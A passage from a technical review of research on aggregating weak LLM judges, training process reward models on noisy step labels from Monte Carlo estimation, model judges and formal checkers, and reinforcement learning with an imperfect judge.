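Weaver needs fewer labels because it uses them only to set the cut-offs and estimate the share of correct solutions. It is still sensitive to both. In a separate test, it chose correctly 79.0% of the time with a fixed cut-off of 0.5, 84.5% with labels for 1% of the data and 87.5% with labels for 5%. The headline result of 87.7% is closer to its result with 5%.

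Dropping weak judges mattered about as much. Weaver's accuracy was 79.4% with all 33 judges and 85.2% without those that had extreme acceptance rates. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the difference was 20.7 points.

The right filter depends on the task. In *Aggregating LLM-Based Weak Verifiers for Spatial Layout Generation*, Zhang, Jones and colleagues (2026) used Weaver to check room and poster designs. Their judges were short programs written by GPT-5.4, and a person labelled about ten designs per task. Weaver generally beat a majority vote, logistic regression and the best single program, but only after Zhang and colleagues replaced its filter. The original filter let through too many bad programs, so they kept only programs that did well on the labelled designs.

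*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) argues that weak judges should be kept because a varied set of them carries useful information for calibration. It also points out that the supposedly different judges in one popular benchmark are often the same model with different prompts.

### Consistent judges and accurate judges

A rater model can also estimate reliability when judges compare two texts instead of marking one as right or wrong. In the model of Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, the probability that judge k prefers text i to text j is

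1 / (1 + exp( −(s_i − s_j) / σ_k ))

Here s_i is the quality of text i and σ_k is the noise level of judge k. If one text is better than another by 1 unit, a judge with σ = 0.5 prefers it with probability 0.88, and a judge with σ = 2 prefers it with probability 0.62. The model estimates all the qualities and noise levels together, without human labels.

Qian and colleagues tested the method with eight small open models that compared news summaries. The correlation with human rankings was 0.505, compared with 0.494 when all judges had equal weight. The best single judge reached 0.504, so the main benefit was matching that judge without knowing in advance which one it was.

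The judges' estimated noise levels, σ, followed their consistency more closely than their accuracy. A judge is inconsistent if it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The correlation between 1/σ and consistency was 0.90, compared with 0.72 for agreement with humans. A judge that always prefers the longer summary is perfectly consistent, so if most of the panel did this, the model would assign them low noise. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that no method without labels can distinguish a consistent, biased majority from a correct minority.

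### Nine judges with two effective votes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* measures how much independent information a panel of nine judges contains. The judges came from seven model families and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They labelled 1,000 items from each of three datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, a judge decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it chooses the more plausible of two hypotheses. Each item also has labels from 100 people, and the study treats the majority label as correct.

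The study records a 1 whenever a judge is wrong about an item and a 0 otherwise, and then computes the correlation between every two judges' records. On MNLI the average correlation was 0.391. To convert this into a number of votes, suppose that k judges' records each have variance v and every pair has correlation r. The variance of their average is v(1 + (k − 1)r)/k, while the average of n independent records has variance v/n. The two are equal when

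n = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

For the nine judges on MNLI, this gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation would not raise this number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The figures for SNLI and AlphaNLI were 2.35 and 2.48. Asking the judges to reason before answering lowered the MNLI figure to 1.94, so reasoning made their errors more alike.

Judges from different companies were almost as correlated as judges from the same company, and the most correlated pair was Claude and Gemini, at 0.60. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 MNLI items, compared with less than one expected if their errors were independent. When all nine gave the same label, it was wrong 9.1% of the time.

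The study simulated judges that vote independently but have the same error rates as the actual judges, to see how an independent panel would have performed. The simulation used separate error rates for each true label and for three levels of disagreement among the human annotators. The table compares the simulated panel with the actual one and includes a fourth dataset, RewardBench, in which judges choose the better of two chatbot answers.

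| Accuracy | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Dawid-Skene | 70.7% | 77.6% | 89.5% | 92.7% |
| Vote weighted by accuracy | 72.2% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Simulated independent judges | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

The majority vote fell short of the simulation by 22.0, 14.0, 7.6 and 6.8 points. Dawid-Skene and the weighted vote closed at most 11% of this gap, with the maximum on AlphaNLI, and Dawid-Skene widened the gap on MNLI. The study concludes that the gap comes from correlation among the judges, not from the method of combining them.

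The evidence for the first half of this conclusion is strong, but the evidence about methods is weaker. The weighted vote hardly differs from a majority vote. If the weights are the judges' accuracies, which range from 0.644 to 0.718 on MNLI, four judges can never outvote five, since 4 × 0.718 is less than 5 × 0.644. A third method, which also accounted for the correlations, closed 21% of the shortfall on RewardBench but did worse than the majority vote on AlphaNLI. The study did not test models that include hidden confounders or couplings between judges, such as CARE or those of Balasubramanian and colleagues, which raised accuracy on other tasks.

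The simulation's three levels of human disagreement can't capture everything that makes an item hard for language models, so some of the shortfall may still reflect shared difficulty. Some of the errors may also reflect differences between the models' standards and people's. When all nine judges were wrong, half of the confusions came from overusing the label "contradiction", which suggests that the models apply it more readily than people do. Only 179 of the MNLI items had a label that at least 80% of the human annotators agreed on, but even on those items the panel had just 2.67 effective votes, so ambiguity doesn't explain most of the correlation.

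The worst case for error detection is a mistake that every judge accepts. *JuryProbe* (2026) studies this case for false factual claims and rechecks the panel's riskiest acceptances against evidence.

### A different kind of judge with the same errors

Judges of a different design might make different mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested this by comparing two *decision models*, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with low-cost language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. Decision models give a probability for each permitted answer and write no reasoning, whereas the language models reason before they answer. All the judges applied the same written criteria to 5,003 human-rated cases, including essays, chatbot replies and chemistry answers.

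The decision models were often about as accurate as the language models, which cost at least 16 times as much. But the two kinds of judge were wrong about the same cases. The researchers took Jev's 12 most confident errors in each of seven datasets and looked at the three language models' verdicts on those 84 cases. Of these 252 verdicts, 96.0% repeated Jev's wrong answer. The expected share was 50.3%, based on how often each language model gives that wrong answer to other cases with the same criterion and human rating. For the Decider, the observed share was 86.5% and the expected share was 47.9%.

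As a result, combining the judges brought little benefit. The researchers calculated what would happen if a decision model judged every case and passed the uncertain ones to one of the low-cost language models. This would have improved on the best single judge by at most 2.7 points, even when they used the human ratings to choose the threshold for "uncertain". A jury's median verdict was never significantly better than the verdict of its most accurate judge.

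These errors are measured against human ratings, which are themselves uncertain. On datasets with several raters per case, 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors were on cases where the raters had disagreed. On six of the seven datasets with graded ratings, Jev and all three language models gave lower ratings than people did on average. The human raters may have followed conventions that the written criteria didn't mention. If so, the judges' shared errors would come more from a common standard than from a common blind spot, but a panel's agreement would be just as misleading about what the raters think.

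### A jury that solves the problem

Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, reports a much better result for combining models, but each model solves the problem once, without seeing the others' work, instead of judging solutions. The most common final answer wins. The jury consisted of Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5. In the main test, the jury chose among 12 answers from Qwen3-235B, and Liu compared its choices with those of trained reward models.

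| Method of choosing | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common of the 12 answers | 95.2% | 36.7% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 94.6% | 50.0% | 33.3% | 32.3% |
| AceMath-72B (outcome reward model) | 95.6% | 56.7% | 36.7% | 30.3% |
| Jury | 96.6% | 56.7% | 40.0% | 35.9% |
| Perfect choice | 98.6% | 56.7% | 43.3% | 53.0% |

The jury matched or beat every reward model on all four benchmarks. Its lead over the PRM is statistically significant on MATH-500 but not on GPQA. Each AIME competition has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points.

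The comparison also favours the jury because it can use three strong models' own solutions, while a PRM has only the 12 candidates. When the four models answered AIME 2024 directly, their most common answer was right 70.0% of the time, so some of the other models may be better at these problems than Qwen3-235B. Liu partly addresses this by comparing panels matched for size and accuracy. On AIME 2024, panels of distinct models beat repeated samples from one model by 12.5 to 16.7 points. The GPQA scores are harder to interpret because Qwen3-235B scored 33.3%, below the 42.9% that Saad-Falcon and colleagues report for a single attempt by the older Llama 3.3 70B. A problem such as truncated answers may have lowered Qwen3-235B's score.

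The models' errors were no more independent than those of the nine judges. Their average correlation was 0.47, which by the formula above gives four models only 1.7 effective votes. Voting helped anyway because models that failed on the same problem usually gave different wrong answers. Liu expresses this in a formula for the probability that all M models agree on one wrong answer:

s^M × ∏_{j=0}^{M−1} [ (1 − a)k + j ] / (k + j), with k = 1/ρ − 1

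Here a is the models' average accuracy, ρ is the correlation between their errors, and s is the probability that a model that errs gives the most tempting wrong answer. The product is the probability that all M models are wrong. With a = 0.7, ρ = 0.47 and four models, it is 11.4%, compared with 0.8% if errors were independent. If s = 0.3, all four models give the same wrong answer on only 0.09% of problems. If only one wrong answer is possible, s = 1 and this rises to 11.4%.

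The measured rates follow this pattern. All the models agreed on a wrong answer to 0.4% of MATH-500 problems, which have open-ended answers, but to 14.3% of the questions in MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

### Why the results differ

Much of the apparent conflict arises because different baselines lead to different conclusions. On MNLI, the nine-judge panel was right 72.0% of the time, which is 4.5 points better than its average member, 0.2 points better than its best member and 22 points worse than nine simulated independent judges. The average member is the relevant baseline for someone who has no labels and would otherwise pick a judge at random. Someone with enough labels to identify the best judge gains little from adding the other eight.

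The judges' quality also varied much more in some studies than in others. The nine judges on MNLI had error rates between 28% and 36%, so even ideal weights would be similar to one another. The judges' success rates in Weaver differed by as much as 37.5 points, and a plain average gives the worst judge the same influence as the best.

The tasks differ as well. Weaver has to find one correct solution among 100 and can succeed while misjudging most of the others, whereas the nine judges had to label every item. The jury also has an advantage in mathematics because wrong answers can differ from one another, while judges choosing between two options all give the same answer when they are wrong.

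Finally, the studies used different standards of truth. Weaver and the jury were tested mostly on questions with a definite answer. The nine judges and the decision models were mostly compared with human opinion, where an error that several judges share may be a defensible reading. Judges can still make correlated errors on questions with definite answers, as the jury's results on MMLU-Pro show.

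### From whole answers to steps

The closest experiment to a panel of step judges is in biology. *DC-W2S* (Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues, 2026) collected six labels for each step in 351,000 solutions to questions about how switching off one gene affects another. Three labels came from Qwen3-32B with different background information in the prompt, and three were Monte Carlo labels from smaller Qwen3 models. A majority vote decided the final label. When choosing among eight solutions, a PRM trained on these labels had an average F1 of 68.5, compared with 66.9 for a PRM trained on a single source.

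This is weak evidence that combining step labels helps. Chan and colleagues had no expert step labels, so they could measure only the final answers, not the accuracy of the vote. All six sources were Qwen3 models that relied on the correct final answer, so they probably shared many errors. The main experiments used no rater model, so they don't show whether weighting the sources would have worked better than counting them equally.

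The jury's advantage is unlikely to carry over to judging steps. Two judges that are both mistaken about a step must give the same verdict, which is the case s = 1 in the formula. If judges instead report the position of the first error, they can give different wrong answers, but "no error" is a common one. In the physics solutions of Yeadon and colleagues, it made up about half of all wrong verdicts (38% out of 74%). A jury that compares final answers also can't replace step judges, because it would accept the flawed solution to the x² problem along with the sound ones.

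In another respect, rater models may have more to offer for steps than the nine-judge study suggests. Many step judges miss most errors but raise few false alarms. Take nine judges like B and C in the Dawid-Skene example, which each catch 40% of wrong steps and flag 5% of correct ones, and suppose that 20% of steps are wrong. If the verdicts are conditionally independent, these methods misclassify the following shares of steps:

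| Method | Steps misclassified |
|---|---|
| One judge | 16.0% |
| Majority vote (at least five flags) | 14.7% |
| Dawid-Skene (at least three flags) | 5.3% |

The majority vote barely helps because five lenient judges rarely flag the same wrong step. The Dawid-Skene model accounts for their leniency, and three flags are enough for it to mark a step as wrong.

The formula for effective votes would be misleading here. The judges' errors have a correlation of 0.36 because all of them err mainly on wrong steps, and at this correlation the formula gives nine judges only 2.3 effective votes. Yet the judges are conditionally independent, which is all the Dawid-Skene model requires. For step judges, it would be better to compute correlations separately for wrong and correct steps. The simulation in the nine-judge study does something similar by using separate error rates for each true label.

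Much of this gain would disappear if the judges made the same mistakes. If every judge missed the same half of the wrong steps and caught 75% of the other half, the detection rate would still be 40%, but no way of combining the nine verdicts could reduce the share of misclassified steps much below 10%.

Weaver's small labelled sample would also take more work to produce for steps. When a question has a known answer, a program can label all 100 solutions by checking their final answers, but an expert has to read each step. Labelling 1% of a dataset of 10,000 steps would give only a rough estimate of the base rate. If 5% of steps are wrong, the estimate would have a standard error of about two percentage points.

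## Experiments: training process reward models on imperfect labels

A process reward model can become more accurate than its training labels, because random labelling errors, unlike systematic ones, partly cancel out over many examples. The systematic errors differ depending on whether the labels come from people, model judges or Monte Carlo estimation.

### Three label sources compared

Zhang and colleagues on Alibaba's Qwen team trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on each kind of label. For the Monte Carlo labels, Qwen2.5-Math models generated eight continuations from each step, and the step was accepted if at least one succeeded. For the judge labels, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct checked the same 860,000 solutions. The human labels came from PRM800K. The last column shows how often each PRM picked a correct answer from eight solutions, averaged over seven benchmarks.

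| Labels | Training examples | *ProcessBench* F1 | GSM8K part | Omni-MATH part | Best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 860,000 | 40.1 | 74.0 | 19.8 | 65.9% |
| Model judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 60.9 | 36.1 | 65.3% |
| Human | 264,000 | 56.5 | 68.2 | 44.3 | 64.9% |

The first two rows are directly comparable because both methods labelled the same solutions. The judge labels gave a better PRM overall, but the judge was ten times the size of the PRM, so the PRM was partly copying a stronger model. The PRM still scored well below the judge, which scores 61.2 on *ProcessBench*.

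Besides the labeller, the human row differs in its problems and solutions. PRM800K covers only competition problems. Its solutions come from another company's model, and Lightman and colleagues deliberately chose many convincing wrong ones. Any of these differences could have contributed to the ten-point lead over the judge labels. The human row also has fewer examples, which would reduce that lead.

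The Monte Carlo PRM does well on grade-school problems but poorly on olympiad ones. On OlympiadBench it accepted 41% of the correct solutions, compared with 97% for the judge-trained PRM and 87% for the human-trained one.

### Why choosing answers reverses the ranking

In the last column of the table, the three PRMs rank in the reverse of their order on *ProcessBench*. But the differences are small, and all three did worse than a majority vote among the eight solutions (66.2%). About two thirds of the gap between the Monte Carlo and human rows comes from one benchmark, Minerva Math, where the gap is 13 of 272 problems. The reversal is therefore weak evidence that Monte Carlo labels are better for choosing answers.

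There is still reason to expect the two tests to disagree. The test that has a PRM choose among eight solutions scores only the final answer, so a PRM isn't penalized for accepting a flawed solution with a correct answer and can lose a point for rejecting it. *ProcessBench* contains 259 such solutions to Omni-MATH problems. A PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's public Monte Carlo labels found the error in 1.2% of them, and the PRM trained on human labels found it in 28.2%.

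The Qwen team also checked which step of a solution PRMs score lowest. For four public PRMs, it was the last step, which usually states the answer, in more than 40% of solutions, so these PRMs work partly as outcome reward models. The team recommends ranking solutions by the last step's score alone when a PRM was trained on Monte Carlo labels, because that score already estimates whether the solution ends correctly. But in the team's own results for three such public PRMs, ranking by the last score did slightly worse than ranking by the product of all the scores.

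### A Monte Carlo label depends on who finishes the solution

The Monte Carlo procedure is a judge with a detection rate and a false-alarm rate, and both depend on the completer, the model that writes the continuations. Let s_c be the probability that a continuation from a correct step reaches the right answer, and s_w the same probability after a wrong step. If one success in eight is enough for acceptance, and the continuations are independent,

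detection rate = (1 − s_w)⁸

false-alarm rate = (1 − s_c)⁸

A strong completer can recover from a wrong step, which raises s_w and lowers the detection rate. A weak completer can fail even after a correct step, which lowers s_c and raises the false-alarm rate. The table uses made-up probabilities for a strong completer (s_c = 0.9, s_w = 0.3) and for a weak one on a hard problem (s_c = 0.2, s_w = 0.02).

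| Completer | Successes required | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Youden's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 1 of 8 | 6% | 0% | 0.06 |
| Strong | 4 of 8 | 81% | 0% | 0.81 |
| Weak | 1 of 8 | 85% | 17% | 0.68 |
| Weak | 4 of 8 | 100% | 94% | 0.06 |

No single threshold suits both completers, which may explain why researchers disagree about where to set it. The Qwen team tried every threshold from one success to seven, and the PRM got worse as the threshold rose. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026), however, reports that steps accepted after very few successes behave like wrong steps mislabelled as correct, often because a continuation corrected itself by chance.

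*SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) measured these errors by running four completers on the expert-labelled solutions in *ProcessBench*. The share of wrong labels was 56.2% with Llama-3.1-8B as the completer and 51.8% with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Labels that put the first error too early came mostly from questions that the completer rarely solved. Labels that put it too late were spread fairly evenly across questions for Llama, however often it solved them, but were concentrated on questions that the stronger Qwen model usually solved.

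Their remedy starts with how often the completer solves the question from scratch. They keep questions that it solves often enough, and a step's soft label is the success rate after that step divided by this overall rate, capped at 1. For example, if two of eight continuations succeed after a step and the completer solves the question 25% of the time from scratch, the step has not lowered the success rate and its label is 1. If the completer always solves the question from scratch, the label is 0.25. They use soft labels only for the two steps before the apparent first error, where misplaced labels are most common.

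This procedure lowered the share of wrong labels to 19.1% for Llama and 29.4% for Qwen. Part of the decrease probably comes from removing questions the completer seldom solves. That would also explain why Llama, the weaker model, had cleaner labels, since Qwen's late labels are on the remaining questions.

A PRM trained on 197,000 of these examples scored 59.1 on *ProcessBench*, slightly above the 56.5 of the PRM trained on human labels. But the lead comes from the two easier sets. On OlympiadBench the new PRM accepted only 48% of correct solutions, so it still raised false alarms on hard problems. In a sample of 60 errors, it caught 15 of 20 calculation errors, 9 of 20 logical errors and 10 of 20 conceptual errors. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't find errors in solutions with a correct answer, such as the lost minus sign in the x² example.

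### Keeping only the labels that agree

*Consensus filtering* combines two of the sources. The Qwen team kept a solution only if the Monte Carlo labels and the judge agreed on where the first error was. About 40% of the 860,000 solutions passed, and a PRM trained on them did about as well on *ProcessBench* as one trained on all the judge labels. The team then filtered a larger set of 3 million examples down to 1.5 million. The resulting 7B PRM scored 73.5, compared with 61.2 for the 72B judge that helped label its data. The judge's labels alone are unlikely to explain this, so the Monte Carlo labels probably added useful information.

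The accuracy of the filtered labels depends on whether the two sources err independently. Suppose each source finds the correct position for 60% of solutions, and its mistakes are spread evenly over five other positions. If the mistakes are independent, the filter keeps 39% of solutions, and 92% of the kept labels are right. Now suppose that both sources make the same mistake on 10% of all solutions, while each is still right 60% of the time overall. The filter then keeps 52% of solutions, and only 77% of the kept labels are right. The shared mistakes always pass the filter, so they rise from 10% of all solutions to 19% of the kept ones.

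Some evidence suggests that bad labels survive consensus filtering. Ding and colleagues applied a consensus filter with another judge, QwQ-32B, to 100,000 examples. The PRM scored 52.5 with ordinary Monte Carlo labels and 60.8 with labels they had cleaned before filtering. If the filter had removed all the errors, cleaning the labels first would have made less difference.

The filter also removes many correct solutions to hard problems from the PRM's training data. With the weak completer from the table, each correct step has a 17% chance of a false alarm, so a correct ten-step solution has an 84% chance of at least one. When that happens, even a perfect judge would disagree with the Monte Carlo labels, so the filter would drop the solution.

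The filtered data also contain few correctly labelled solutions with a flawed step and a correct answer. Monte Carlo labels usually accept these solutions, so if the judge catches the error, the two sources disagree and the solution is removed. If the judge misses it, the solution stays and is labelled as error-free. The Qwen team's filtered 7B PRM still found the error in 56% of the Omni-MATH solutions of this type, twice as many as the human-trained PRM, so it must have learned to recognise such errors mostly from solutions that reached a wrong answer.

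A rater model would keep the disputed solutions and weight the two verdicts by their reliability. Suppose the judge reports no error in the four-step solution from the section on locating the first error, but the Monte Carlo labels put the first error at step 2. The judge and the 10% chance of an error at each step are the same as in that section. If the labels come from the weak completer, the probability of no error is 0.79, and the probability that the first error is at step 2 is 0.13. If they come from the strong completer, there is almost certainly an error in step 1 or 2, because that completer hardly ever fails eight times after a correct step. The consensus filter would discard the solution in both cases.

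The PRM could then train on the probability that each prefix is free of errors. With the weak completer, these probabilities are 0.98, 0.86, 0.83 and 0.79 for the four steps. They differ from the soft Monte Carlo labels that the Qwen team tested, which performed much worse than hard labels after filtering. A soft Monte Carlo label can be low for an undoubtedly correct step if the problem is hard.

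### Letting a model correct its own labels

*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) keeps all the solutions and changes the labels instead. It starts with 128,000 solutions containing about a million steps, with Monte Carlo labels from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct.

Their first correction deals with completers that recover from a mistake. A small language model reads each successful continuation and checks whether a later step explicitly corrects the step being labelled. If so, the continuation counts as a failure for that step. In one solution, a step treats 481 as prime, although 481 = 13 × 37. A PRM trained on the original labels scored this step 88.9 out of 100, and one trained on the corrected labels scored it 42.6. The method doesn't help when an error cancels out without being explicitly corrected, as in the x² example.

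The second correction is a training loop:

1. Train a PRM on the current labels.
2. Use it to score every step in the training data.
3. Where the score r differs from the label y by more than a threshold δ, replace y with r. Leave the other labels alone.
4. Train again on the new labels.

Xie and colleagues ran three rounds with thresholds of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

| Training | *ProcessBench* F1 | OlympiadBench: first errors found | OlympiadBench: correct solutions accepted | Best of eight |
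|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo labels | 30.4 | 12.6% | 60.1% | 71.5% |
| After the first correction | 44.3 | 22.5% | 61.2% | 74.7% |
| After the loop as well | 57.4 | 35.8% | 60.5% | 75.9% |

The total gain is 27 points of F1, but the baseline is weak, since the Qwen team's larger Monte Carlo dataset gave 40.1. The paper also gives slightly different scores in different places for the PRM before the loop (67.6 and 64.3 on GSM8K), so each correction's share of the gain is approximate. When choosing among eight solutions, the final PRM matched a majority vote, which scored 75.8%.

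### When confidence helps and when it entrenches mistakes

Xie and colleagues justify the loop by arguing that few labels are wrong after the first correction, so when a label and a prediction strongly disagree, the label is more likely to be wrong. Their own measurements don't fit this well, since the accuracy of the Monte Carlo labels rose from 66.5% to 69.3% against the human labels in PRM800K, which leaves almost a third of them wrong.

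The argument also gets the condition backwards, because the loop has more to gain when the labels are bad. Suppose a share ε of labels is wrong, the PRM is wrong on a share m of steps, and the two kinds of error are independent. When the PRM and a label disagree, the label is the wrong one with probability

ε(1 − m) / [ ε(1 − m) + m(1 − ε) ]

When the PRM and a label disagree, the PRM is more likely to be right only if the label error rate ε is greater than the PRM's own error rate m. With 31% of labels wrong, a PRM that errs on 20% of steps is right in 64% of disagreements. A PRM that errs on 40% of steps is right in only 40% of disagreements, so replacing the labels with its judgements makes the labels worse.

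A PRM can be more accurate than its labels when their errors are random. Suppose 25% of the labels on a certain type of correct step are wrong. A PRM that can't tell these steps apart learns the average label, 0.75. With δ = 0.3, the loop keeps the labels of 1 and replaces the labels of 0 with 0.75. The average label rises to 0.94, so the loop has removed most of the noise.

Suppose the completer nearly always recovers from a certain type of wrong step, so that 90% of these steps are labelled correct. The PRM learns a score of 0.9. The loop keeps the 90% of labels that are wrong and replaces the 10% that are right, which raises the average to 0.99. In both cases, the loop reinforces the majority label among steps that look alike to the PRM.

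The OlympiadBench results fit this account. After the first correction, the loop was mainly supposed to repair labels that marked correct steps as wrong because the completer had failed later. It found many more errors, but the share of correct solutions it accepted stayed at about 60%. If a completer regularly fails on hard problems, most of the labels there are wrong, and the loop has no basis for changing them.

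Expert labels on a sample of the changed steps would show which effect is larger. The sample should include hard problems, because an average improvement could hide a loss on them.

### Checking steps with a mathematics program

A more direct remedy for shared mistakes is to use a source of labels that errs for different reasons. *GroundedPRM* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) checks steps with Wolfram Alpha, a program that solves equations and does algebra. A language model turns each step into a query, such as a pair of equations to solve, and then compares the program's output with the step. Each step's label combines the result of its own check, the average result of the checks on later steps, and whether the final answer is correct.

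The PRM trained on 40,000 examples with tool-based labels scored 39.7 on *ProcessBench*, compared with 31.5 for Math-Shepherd's PRM, which was trained on 445,000. A PRM trained on 40,000 human-labelled examples from PRM800K scored 39.0. With 10,000 examples each, the tool-based labels led by 35.0 to 25.9.

Training on the tool checks alone gave a score of 35.0, and training on the final answers alone gave 1.7. A PRM that accepts every step would score 0, so the second version had learned almost nothing. Its score is weak evidence about Monte Carlo labels in general, because other PRMs trained on them score around 30.

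Wolfram Alpha is reliable on the calculation it receives, but that calculation may not cover the whole step. In one example, a solution factorises 168 as 2³ × 7, leaving out the factor 3, and gives the greatest common factor of 180 and 168 as 252. The version that relied only on step checks accepted this solution. The method also drops solutions that the tool can't verify, which favours algebra and arithmetic over proofs. Even on grade-school problems, the final PRM rejected 32% of correct solutions.

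### Checking steps with a proof assistant

Proof assistants such as Lean can check a full argument if someone writes it in a formal language. Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *LeanPRM*, had Claude models write each step of a proof twice, once in ordinary prose and once in Lean. The models never saw Lean's feedback, so their mistakes stayed in the proofs. Lean then checked the formal steps in order, and each prose step received the same label as its Lean version. Every step after the first failure was counted as wrong.

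A formal step can also fail because of a coding mistake, even when the mathematics is sound. A second model therefore tried once to repair the syntax and classified the failures that remained. To check the labels, the researchers had Claude Opus 5 review 99 proofs with the labels hidden. It disputed only one of the 52 "correct" labels, but found no error in 20 of the 47 proofs labelled incorrect.

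The false alarms were concentrated in some types of failure. Where the classifier attributed the failure to the formalisation, for example a rewrite in the wrong direction, the reviewer judged 77% to 93% of the flagged steps sound. The researchers removed these proofs but kept the two largest classes of supposed mathematical errors, in each of which the reviewer still judged 13 of 30 flagged steps sound. Some of the steps judged sound may be wrong, since model judges often miss errors. Even so, Lean tends to flag sound steps, which is the opposite of a lenient judge's tendency to accept wrong ones. Lean's acceptance of a step is therefore much stronger evidence than its flags, which makes it useful to combine with a lenient judge in a rater model.

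The final dataset has 10,634 proofs with 152,005 labelled steps. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained one 4-billion-parameter verifier on it and another on PRM800K, using the same number of updates for each. Each benchmark in the table has its own measure, so the scores are comparable only within a row.

| Benchmark | Untrained model | PRM800K labels | Lean labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out Lean-checked proofs | 48.2 | 60.3 | 74.7 |
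| *Hard2Verify* | 37.1 | 63.1 | 72.8 |
| Proofs of olympiad problems | 53.8 | 57.0 | 66.4 |
| PRMBench (first errors) | 42.5 | 43.3 | 47.4 |
| *ProcessBench* | 74.3 | 83.0 | 74.9 |

The Lean labels did better on four benchmarks and barely helped on *ProcessBench*. This may be partly because Lean rejects a true claim that lacks adequate justification, as the *Hard2Verify* annotators did, while *ProcessBench* counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects the solution's validity.

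The method's main limit is coverage. It works only on theorems that someone has already stated formally, and 98% of the proofs come from two collections of such statements, mostly in algebra, inequalities and number theory.

*Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (Kamoi, Zhang et al., 2025) avoids the mismatch between prose and code by training on the formal steps. Two programs, Z3 and Isabelle, labelled 40,000 steps in logic puzzles and proofs about grade-school problems. Although the training data contained no ordinary prose solutions, the PRM became better at judging them. On *ProcessBench*, the chance that Qwen2.5-7B scored a random correct step above a random wrong one rose from 75.9% to 85.8%. The labels are accurate for the formal steps, but a PRM can't learn from them about errors that appear only in prose, such as misreading the question.

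## Reinforcement learning with a judge that errs

A policy model that trains on a judge's verdicts learns to write whatever the judge accepts, including some mistakes. Rad and colleagues found that whether wrong solutions die out or take over during training depends on the sign of Youden's index, J. In this section, J usually describes verdicts on whole solutions.

### Why the sign of J matters

Their analysis covers *group-normalised* training, whose best-known version is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). For each problem, training works as follows:

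1. The policy model writes a group of solutions, often 8 or 16.
2. The judge gives each solution a reward r, which is 1 if it accepts the solution and 0 if it doesn't.
3. Each solution's *advantage* is r minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.
4. The update makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

If the judge accepts two of eight solutions, those two have an advantage of 1.73 and the other six have −0.58.

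Suppose the judge rejects a share f of correct solutions and a share d of wrong ones. A correct solution earns 1 − f on average and a wrong one earns 1 − d, so correct solutions earn J = d − f more. Subtracting the group average leaves this difference unchanged, and dividing by the standard deviation σ makes it J/σ.

Let b be the probability that the policy's solution is wrong, and let z be the log-odds, ln[b/(1 − b)]. In the simplest version of the analysis, each wrong solution moves z by 1 − b times its advantage, and each correct solution moves it by −b times its advantage. Wrong solutions appear with probability b and correct ones with probability 1 − b, so the average change in z is proportional to

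b(1 − b) × (average advantage of wrong solutions − average advantage of correct ones) = −b(1 − b) J/σ

A small change in z changes b by b(1 − b) times as much. With a learning rate η, the expected change per update is therefore

change in b = −η × (J/σ) × b²(1 − b)²

Every factor except J is positive. If J is above 0, wrong solutions become rarer with each update. If J is 0, they show no trend, and if J is below 0, they become more common until the policy produces almost nothing else. Rad and colleagues call this a phase transition. The formula also gives no change when b = 1, because a policy that never solves a problem has no correct solutions to reinforce.

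Training is slower when J is smaller. Rad and colleagues estimate that at J = 0.5, it takes about twice as many steps as with a perfect judge. This estimate is correct when half of the solutions are wrong and the judge errs on 25% of both correct and wrong solutions. When only 5% are wrong, the same judge makes learning about four times slower than a perfect judge would. A perfect judge would then accept nearly everything, making σ small and magnifying the advantages, but the imperfect judge's false alarms keep σ large.

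### The coding experiments

To test the theory, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs for 10,239 problems. They checked each program with unit tests, then flipped some of the results at random. They trained the model five times at each noise level, for 1,410 updates per run. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of 594 separate problems on the first attempt.

| J | Correct programs rejected | Wrong programs accepted | Problems solved after training |
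|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 10% | 20% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 50% | 60% | 0.2% |

The model improved when J was positive, barely changed when J was zero, and collapsed when J was just below zero. The training software gave over-long programs no reward even if they were correct, which lowers J further and may have contributed to the collapse.

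The formula explains why the two judges with J = 0.3 had different effects. With b = 0.87, σ is 0.19 for the judge that only rejects correct programs and 0.44 for the judge that only accepts wrong ones, so the first judge produces an advantage gap more than twice as large. Rad and colleagues cite a different result, about the last stage of training, but it favours the second judge.

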